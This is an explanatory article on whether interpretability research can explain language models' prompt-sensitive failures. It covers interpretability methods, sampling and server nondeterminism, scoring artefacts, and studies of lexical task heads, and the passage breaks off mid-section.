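# Can Internal Representations Explain Language Models' Seemingly Arbitrary Failures?

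## What makes a failure look arbitrary, and what would count as explaining it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their errors often puzzle users, because a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when the prompt, the text it receives, is worded differently. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, is one way to look for the causes.

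Even very simple tasks show the effect. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, give the antonyms of the same set of words under different prompts. Its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four. One prompt was "The antonym of push is", for the model to finish. Another asked what word is the opposite of the word in the question, and then gave the word. Others listed example pairs such as "narrow: wide". A person who can do the task in one of these forms can do it in all of them.

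A failure looks arbitrary when it depends on something the user considers irrelevant to the request, though it need not be random. A model that gives "pull" as the antonym of "push" under one wording but not another fails in this way, whereas a model that misses it under every wording has a gap in its abilities. The user may also be wrong about what is irrelevant. One of the antonym prompts asks for a word's "antithesis", which a careful reader could take to mean a contrasting idea rather than an opposite word, so a drop in accuracy on that prompt would be less arbitrary than it looks. In either case, an explanation has to identify something in the network that responds to the detail the user dismissed, and show how it leads to the error.

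### One prompt through the network

To process a prompt such as "The antonym of push is", software first splits it into tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Common words get one token each, while a rarer word such as "antonym" may be split into two. The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position and passes through 32 layers. The activations of any part of the network are the numbers it produces on a given input.

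Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, mixes information from those positions in that proportion, and adds the result to the stream. At the last position, where the token is "is", the stream starts out with nothing about "push" or "antonym" in it, so whatever the answer needs has to arrive through attention. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It passes the vector through thousands of simple units called neurons and adds their combined output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer ℓ as

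h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream and a rescaling step, layer normalisation, is left out for simplicity. Since every part only adds, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the heads and MLPs wrote on the way. A researcher can take one head's contribution out of that sum and study it alone. The stream also has room for many kinds of information side by side: *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to addressable memory, in which each head reads and writes only a small part of the space.

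After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If "pull" has the highest probability, the model has done the task. If a different wording of the prompt gives another word the highest probability, the two runs must have diverged somewhere in the computation, and the field's tools are different ways of finding where.

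### Reading activations, and changing them

The logit lens, the simplest tool, applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one, showing which tokens would score highest at that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to project the output of a single layer or head into the vocabulary in the same way, to isolate its contribution to the final scores. Yang and colleagues did this for the prompt "The antonym of push is" in Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. Head 22 in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse". Head 20 in layer 17 gave "opposite" and its equivalents in other languages. Head 12 in layer 25 gave variants of "ant", which may only echo the first letters of "antonym".

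That last head is a reason to be careful with the lens. The lens relies on an intermediate vector already being in the format that the output step expects, and it may not be. More importantly, as Barez and colleagues stress, the lens is correlational. It shows what information someone could recover from the activation, but not whether the network uses it.

To find out, researchers intervene in the model's computation. One intervention, ablation, sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts and lets the rest of the computation run. If the score of "pull" falls when head 22 in layer 13 is ablated, the head was contributing to the answer. If the score doesn't change, the head may still have been contributing, because many behaviours run through redundant pathways and another head may have compensated. A fair test also ablates the same number of randomly chosen components,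 because any damage can lower a score.

Activation patching uses two runs. A researcher might store the head's output on "The antonym of push is", then run "A synonym for push is" and replace the head's output with the stored one. If the answer moves from "shove" towards "pull", the stored output carries something that changes the task. But it could be carrying the answer itself, so Yang and colleagues patched in activations averaged over many prompts, which kept information about the task and removed most of the information about particular answers.

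Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or scales up part of them, to push the output in a given direction. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, the researchers replaced a model's internal "antonym" features with "synonym" ones and changed its answer accordingly, but the synonym features needed about four times their usual activation. In a coding test, Yang and colleagues amplified heads whose outputs named the language Python while the model was completing JavaScript. A weak push did nothing, a moderate one produced Python code 90% of the time, and a strong one made the model repeat the word "Python". Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network relies on that direction in normal use. The harder one has to push, the weaker the evidence about normal use.

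Heads and neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained tool designed to avoid this problem. It rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned set that may run to millions. Each feature is a direction that ideally responds to one recognisable concept. On the antonym prompt, an SAE might show one feature for opposites and another for physical pushing. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but the labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal part at all, and training the same SAE from a different random start can yield a different set.

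Attribution graphs map how features carry influence from the input tokens to an output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built theirs by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to stand in for a model's MLPs. For one prompt at a time, they held the attention weights and normalisation fixed and added back the stand-in's errors, so that the outputs matched the original model's exactly. Each arrow in the graph then has a definite size, the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its direct connection to the target. In their worked example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote the right initial in the right place, and end at a feature that promotes "DAG". A graph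 for the antonym prompt would probably have paths from "antonym" and "push" that meet at "pull".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the graphs must be pruned to be readable. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Without the error correction, the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their graphs by perturbing features in the original model, and the results mostly agreed with the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing the model's steps.

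The most serious omission is why an attention head attends where it does. The graphs only show what information the head moved. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its real effect was to steer attention to the other words. If a prompt fails because a head attends to the wrong word, an attribution graph could show the effects of that error without showing what caused it.

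### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers call the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour a circuit. Formally it is a subgraph: the whole network is a graph G, with heads, MLPs or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and a circuit C keeps some of the nodes and edges and drops the rest. The usual test is to ablate everything outside C and see how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the standard score, called faithfulness:

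f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, usually as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Its value is m(G) for the full model, m(C) when only the circuit runs normally, and m(∅) when activations from a contrasting prompt replace all of the model's own.

Suppose that on "The antonym of push is" the full model scores "pull" 5 points above "shove", so m(G) = 5. When all activations are replaced with those from the synonym prompt, "shove" leads by 3, so m(∅) = −3. When only a candidate circuit is left intact, "pull" leads by 3.4, so f = (3.4 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.8. Circuit-finding methods generally look for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches at least this level, so the candidate would pass. The score can also be above 1 or below 0. If the circuit alone gave "pull" a lead of 6, f would be 1.125, which happens when the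 dropped components had been reducing the right answer's lead. If "shove" led by 4, f would be −0.125, which is worse than with no circuit intact.

People can easily read too much into a high score. Researchers normally compute it over a whole dataset, and Rai and colleagues found that a single circuit could score well while combining parts of two distinct mechanisms, each serving different prompts. Circuit studies also deliberately choose tasks that the model does reliably, since otherwise there is no stable behaviour to recover. A faithful circuit for antonyms therefore describes how the model succeeds. To explain the failures, researchers still have to run the failing prompts and show what the circuit does differently on them.

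### What an explanation can deliver

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for understanding a network. It is the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Plenty of useful work falls short of that, so it helps to separate four things that an explanation of a failure may provide:

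- a description of what is active inside the network when the failure occurs;
- a cause, meaning an internal state whose alteration changes the outcome;
- a prediction of failures on prompts that nobody used in building the explanation;
- a repair that removes the failure and leaves other behaviour intact.

The logit lens and SAEs describe a model's internal representations, while ablation and patching identify causes, but only for the prompts researchers tested. In the philosophy of science, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that for one fixed, well-defined behaviour it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a good causal account, but that an explanation helps most when it allows accurate prediction in new circumstances. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses scientific hypotheses in general, argues that a proposed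 mechanism should also identify the conditions under which the regularity it explains breaks down, which is what people want to know about arbitrary failures.

An accurate description of a failure may not identify its cause, predict new failures or offer a repair. In an invented example, a shop's chatbot tells some customers the wrong closing time. A researcher collects twenty messages that failed, all of which contain semicolons, and twenty that succeeded, none of which do. She finds an SAE feature labeled "legal text" that is active on every failure and inactive on every success. When she ablates the feature, the chatbot still gives the wrong time on all twenty failing messages, so the feature does not cause the error and ablating it is not a repair. The feature matched the failures because it responds to semicolons, as does whatever produces the error. On new messages, the feature is also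 active on "hereinafter", where the answers are right, and inactive on dashes, where they are wrong, so it does not predict failures either.

The four do not build on one another in order. The rule "messages with semicolons fail" fits the forty messages as well as the feature does, and finding it did not require looking inside the network. Deleting semicolons before the text reaches the model might fix those twenty failures while their cause stays unknown. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that a causally tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, since an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. They propose scoring an explanation by how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour, or fix its errors, with the explanation than without it. That seems the right test here. Looking inside the network is slow and expensive, and it is worth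 doing when it does better than the semicolon rule, for instance by letting the researcher predict the trouble with dashes.

People need different things from an explanation of a failure. Users mostly want to predict failures, so that they know when to rephrase a request or check an answer. Developers want to fix failures without breaking something else. Safety auditors have the hardest job, because they must judge a model from a finite set of tests, and a failure that depends on a detail nobody thought relevant is the kind a test set will leave out. Two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a brittle shortcut. An auditor who knew which internal state precedes an error could search for inputs that produce that state, without waiting for a user to encounter one.

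## How much apparent randomness comes from outside the model's representations?

Studying a network's representations can only explain failures that depend on them. A chatbot's reply also depends on how software draws tokens from the network's probabilities, on rounding in the arithmetic and on whether the company's servers are working properly. The number of errors researchers count also depends on how they mark the answers. Any of these can make a model look erratic, and all of them can be explained without a theory of what the model represents.

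### Sampling

The software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides each logit z by T before applying the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between tokens. At temperature zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software simply takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Suppose that after "The antonym of push is" only four tokens have any real chance:

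| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| shove | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| press | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| to | 5% | 1% | 0% |

At temperature 1, someone who sends this prompt twice gets two different answers more than half the time. At temperature 0.5, this happens about 29% of the time. The activations are the same for all three columns. Studying the network might explain why "shove", a synonym, has a 25% chance at temperature 1, but not why it was sampled one time and not the next. The model then continues from "shove", so one unlucky token early in a long reply can lead to a sustained mistake.

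Researchers who collect one reply per prompt can mistake random variation between replies for effects of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in output on creative tasks to differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

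On most commercial servers, rounding causes some randomness to remain even with greedy decoding, which should remove it. Computers store the model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. BF16, the 16-bit format in which most models run, keeps between two and three decimal digits.

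Why would a server add the same numbers in a different order? A common answer is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and whichever finishes first goes first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the scheduling of parallel threads in this way. Horace He rejects that account in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical results every time. The order is fixed for a given workload, he argues, but the workload changes:

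1. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which shifts the logits slightly.
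4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can swap them. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the rest of the reply continues from there.

The content of other people's messages plays no part in this; only the amount of traffic matters.

Horace He tested Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. He sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After he replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all thousand replies were identical. With the fix, a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

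Both continuations about Feynman are true, so that first split did no harm. Splits can do more harm in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 30 competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. At temperature zero in BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve, compared with under two for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length. Each of the 30 problems counts for 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can shift accuracy considerably. On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's replies diverged somewhere in BF16, against 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic.

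They also recorded the probabilities at one point where two runs split. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The near-tie comes from the model, and looking inside the network might explain it, but which word ranks first depends on the server.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that routines like He's, which fix the order of additions on one type of GPU, still give different results on another. It offers a stricter set that gives identical results on both. Few users of a commercial chatbot can choose either set of routines.

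### Faults in the serving software

Besides normal rounding, server faults can affect a model's replies. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse replies, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping bugs.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got bad responses while others noticed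 nothing.

The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. Training can also make a model switch languages, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

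The third bug affected the choice of the next token. Claude's software normally draws only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%, which requires ranking tokens across many chips. In December 2024, engineers found that at temperature zero the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to some steps using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. In the table above, losing the top token would remove "pull" and leave "shove" as the most likely token. An attribution graph for that prompt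 would still have shown the network computing "pull" normally, because the error came after the network had finished.

The third bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

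People outside a company have even less information about why a model's results change. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a repeat test in which Claude Opus 5's result fell by more than the spread of three earlier runs. The prompts and the model's reported name were the same as before, and two other Claude models' results hardly changed. The tests could not establish whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or Opus 5 varied more than the three earlier runs had shown.

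### Scoring

The best-known early figures on prompt sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

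These figures depend on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring, which checks which of the permitted answers the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what it would write. The gaps were even larger when they compared the start of the model's written reply with the expected answer.

Both methods can mark a model down for its phrasing. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that replies "Fifty years" when the answer key has "50 years". A standard word-overlap score gives this reply half marks. Likelihood scoring has a similar weakness. One of the paper's multiple-choice templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that obeys will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply may poorly predict which option it would choose.

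They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each under twelve templates, at temperature zero. They scored the replies in the usual ways and then again with a second language model as judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

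For mathematics, Hua and colleagues got about equally stable results without a judge, using a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions. Results for older models also became more stable, with Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation falling from 14 points to under two. The 76-point gap came from the same Llama 2 family, so some of it was probably scoring error too, although the tasks were different.

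Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but averages can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. If a model gets questions 1 to 90 right under one template and 11 to 100 under another, it scores 90% both times, even though twenty answers have switched between right and wrong. Their human check found something similar. Three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and the verdict was the same every time for only 73% of the questions. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 52%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as further support for their conclusion, but a user who asks one of the other 27% of questions could get a right or wrong answer depending on the template. Their templates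 also changed only the instructions and layout around each question, not the question itself.

A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, given two equivalent wordings, preferred the same reply on only seven of ten questions. But choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking one against a known answer, and Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students on every benchmark except one about stories.

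Likelihood scoring can also be improved. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of the benchmark's wording. This narrowed the gaps between models' scores in different languages, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

### What remains after these corrections

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly separated the effects of wording and sampling in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They reworded the questions themselves, kept only versions that other models judged equivalent, and graded the replies with judges or task-specific scorers. Human annotators agreed with the equivalence checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed. Four models then answered questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7.

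In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the model answered correctly more often than rerunning the same wording did. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the correctness of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B changed in 6.6% of repeated runs and 17.2% of rewordings. At temperature zero, the servers still caused differences in 0.2% to 4.9% of repeated runs, while rewording caused differences in up to 16.4% of cases.

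Faghih and colleagues tested a larger group of more than twenty models and counted the questions that each model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, these made up 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, 37% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 20% to 24% on two mathematics tests and one tool-use test. The counts include some server noise, and they would rise with more wordings, because one differing result is enough for a question to count. On about 15% of TruthfulQA questions, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the others, so a researcher who analyzes a failure on that wording might be studying a question that the model usually gets right.

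These were mostly small models. Among larger ones, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with its reasoning set to the minimum. They made changes that left the correct answer alone and recorded the worst drop in accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added personas or remarks | Paraphrase |
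|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The larger models handle padding much better, but typos only somewhat better, if at all. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the two commercial models' correctness to prompt changes. They ran each prompt once, so that share includes any run-to-run noise and is an upper limit.

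When a model has nearly mastered a task, changing the prompt has little effect on its accuracy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with no extra prompt, with an expert persona and with a strict format. Each model's accuracy varied by at most two points. But a strong model can still fail badly in one format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when the prompt included worked examples in the benchmark's standard layout. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half. Rigid marking is unlikely to explain the difference, because the answers themselves changed.

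*AlienBench* (2026) tested the newest models on an open-ended task with no correct answer, inventing a creature from another planet. Across six wordings of the prompt, the average novelty score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude scored higher under the original wording, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher when the prompt asked for a being that "evolved" on the planet. Chance accounts for some of this variation, since there were ten replies per wording, and asking for a being that evolved is arguably a different request rather than a rewording.

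### Checks to make before looking inside the network

The following order puts the cheap checks first.

1. Save the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, with the settings, the model version and the time. Read the full reply, and mark it by meaning before calling it wrong.
2. Send the identical prompt about twenty times at the usual temperature. If the wrong answer turns up in only some of the replies, the question is why it has that probability, and one bad reply tells you little.
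3. Repeat at temperature zero. If the replies still differ, compare the probabilities of the top two tokens where they split. With an open model, use 32-bit arithmetic or a deterministic mode, which serving programs such as SGLang now offer, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.
4. Try another day and another provider of the same model, or run the weights on a separate machine. A failure that stays behind on one service points to that service.
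5. Write several equivalent prompts and run each one many times. Compare the differences between wordings with the differences within each.

The last step matters even when the earlier ones find nothing. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a fixed set of experimental results. Some gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but a very different list when its wording changed slightly. If a model answers one wording of the antonym question correctly in 19 of 20 runs and another in only 4 of 20, on the same machine and with fair marking, the difference comes from how the network processes the two prompts.

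## Why does rewording a request change whether a model can do the task?

A model may do a task under one wording and fail under another for either of two broad reasons. The network may handle the two prompts with separate machinery, in which case it has two abilities of unequal quality that look like one from outside. Or it may use the same machinery for both prompts but engage it more fully on one. Shared machinery could make failures easier to repair, because a method that engages it on one failing prompt might work on many.

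Yang and colleagues, who found the fourfold range in accuracy on antonyms, looked for mechanisms that different prompts share. They compared instructions, which describe the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), with prompts that contain only examples of it ("Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:"). These are the two most common ways of telling a model what to do. They have almost no words in common, so anything the network does in the same way for both is unlikely to be a reaction to particular words.

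### The tasks and the prompts

The study covers 17 tasks that can be answered in a word or two. Some ask for a fact, such as a country's capital or currency, the maker of a product, or the sport an athlete plays. Others ask for a plural, a past tense, the next item in a sequence, or a translation into French, German or Spanish. The study uses 13 open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

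Nearly every task had six instruction wordings. For the capitals task, one was a sentence to complete, another was the question "What capital city does this country have?" followed by the country's name, and a third was "Country -> Capital", also followed by the name. One wording for the parks task was just "Country?". The example prompts differed in which pairs they contained and how many.

Not all of these wordings are equivalent. "The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the" leaves the answer open, while the other five wordings for musicians list four permitted answers: guitar, piano, violin and trumpet. The list gives the model more information and rules out answers such as "keyboard". Similarly, only some wordings for athletes list "soccer" and "football" as separate options. Without that list, a model could answer "football" for a soccer player, which is correct in most of the world. Differences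 in the information provided therefore explain some of the variation in accuracy on these two tasks. The wordings for capitals are all requests for the same thing, so differences in accuracy between them are harder to explain this way.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang and colleagues wrote a list of words that describe each task. The list for capitals includes "city", "cities" and "capital", and the one for antonyms includes "opposite", "reverse" and the Chinese character for "reverse". They then applied the logit lens to every attention head's output at the last position of the prompt. A head counts as a lexical task head for a given task and prompting style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the task's list.

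Chance alone would rarely reach that threshold. The longer lists have about two dozen entries, and ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include one of them about 0.2% of the time. But heads don't draw tokens at random, and one that favoured "next" on every text would qualify for the next-item task without responding to the task.

The same head often gives similar words under both prompting styles:

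| Task | Head | Top words with an instruction | Top words with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns | cities, towns |
| Maker of a product | Layer 17, head 4 | companies, organisation, publishers | organisation, publisher |
| Plural | Layer 18, head 8 | multiple, single | trio, dozen, multiple |
| French translation | Layer 24, head 3 | French, France | French, France |
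| Currency | Layer 23, head 22 | money | currency, foreign, money |

The entries for examples are more surprising. The prompt "Ecuador: Quito; England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains no word for "city", yet the head's output decodes to one. The network represents what the pairs have in common in a form that decodes to an English word, and in some cases to Chinese or Russian words with the same meaning.

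Many of these heads aren't tied to one task. Head 4 in layer 17 gives "organisation" for products, "countries" for parks and "profession" for occupations. Head 13 in layer 9 gives "Python" when the model is completing Python code and "JavaScript" when it is completing JavaScript. It may be more accurate to think of such a head as a place where the network represents the kind of answer the prompt calls for. For most of the factual tasks, the words name only the kind of answer, not how it relates to the thing in the question. For instance, the word lists for the park and landmark tasks both consist of words for "country".

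Other outputs look like words copied from the prompt, or like noise. On example prompts such as "Hirkan National Park: Azerbaijan", head 23 in layer 24 gives "National", which it could have copied from the park's name. On antonym examples, head 17 in layer 31 gives "wrong", "such", "that" and "same".

On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task overlapped between instructions and examples. Picking 30 of the 1,024 heads at random for each style would give an overlap of about 3%. This comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because the search looked for the same words in both styles, so a head with a general bias towards words for cities would count in both. The 73% covers only heads that were consistently active on prompts the model answered correctly, so it shows that the two styles mostly engage the same heads when both work.

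Yang and colleagues also found the heads in the base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so the heads don't originate in the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They were mostly in the same places in the base models, but there were fewer of them for most tasks.

### Do these heads produce the answer?

A head's output could decode to "cities" under both styles and have no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, Yang and colleagues used prompts with the task removed. Given only "Japan:", a model has no reason to name the capital rather than the currency, or to name either. They ran the model on many proper capital-city prompts and averaged each lexical task head's output:

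Ā(h) = (1/N) × Σ A(h, i)

where A(h, i) is the output of head h at the last position of prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. Then they ran "Japan:" and replaced the output of each of these heads with its average. If the model now answers "Tokyo", the heads have supplied the missing task.

They kept the heads and bare prompts the same and changed only the source of the averages, which came either from examples or from one of several instruction wordings. They used a related task as a control, because activations from almost any prompt about countries might make place names more likely. Depending on the task, the lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

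So the heads do influence the answer, but they supply nearly everything the model needs for some tasks and very little for others. The high figures should also be read with caution when a task has few possible answers. The average over musician prompts mixes only four instruments, compared with a hundred different capitals for the capital-city prompts. On one of the musician prompts, head 14 in layer 21 gives both "guitar" and "instrument". Patching in such an average could raise accuracy by making the model output "guitar" more often.

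How does a head that writes "city" lead the model to "Tokyo"? Yang and colleagues identified a second group, retrieval heads, whose ten highest-scoring tokens include the correct answer itself on at least 10% of prompts. (The name has another use in the field. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, mean by it the heads that find facts in long documents, such as company filings.) The proposed mechanism for "The capital city of Japan is" has three steps:

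1. Lexical task heads write a vector into the residual stream at the last position that represents "city" or "capital".
2. Retrieval heads in later layers read that vector and look back at "Japan", where the network has gathered many facts: its capital, its currency, its continent.
3. The task vector works as a filter, so that "Tokyo" gets through and "yen" mostly doesn't.

The way attention works limits how this filter can operate. A head's output at the last position is

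output = Σ a(j) × v(j)

where v(j) is what the head reads from position j, and a(j) is the attention weight on that position. By the time a lexical task head writes to the last position, nothing it does can change what a later head reads from "Japan". It can change how strongly that head attends to "Japan", and it can change what the head reads from the last position itself. One plausible picture is that different heads read out capitals and currencies, and the task vector determines which of them attend to the country's name.

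A head can also meet the definition of a lexical task head without being able to do any of this. Head 7 in layer 31 gives "French" on translation prompts, but it is in the last layer (the numbering starts at zero), so there are no later retrieval heads for it to affect. It can only change the output scores directly or through the final MLP.

### Failure as a weak signal

If success depends on these heads, failure may come from prompts that engage them too little. Three lines of evidence support this.

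Some prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and produced larger outputs from them, than prompts that led to wrong answers. This is the most direct comparison, but it shows only a correlation, and the pattern did not hold everywhere.

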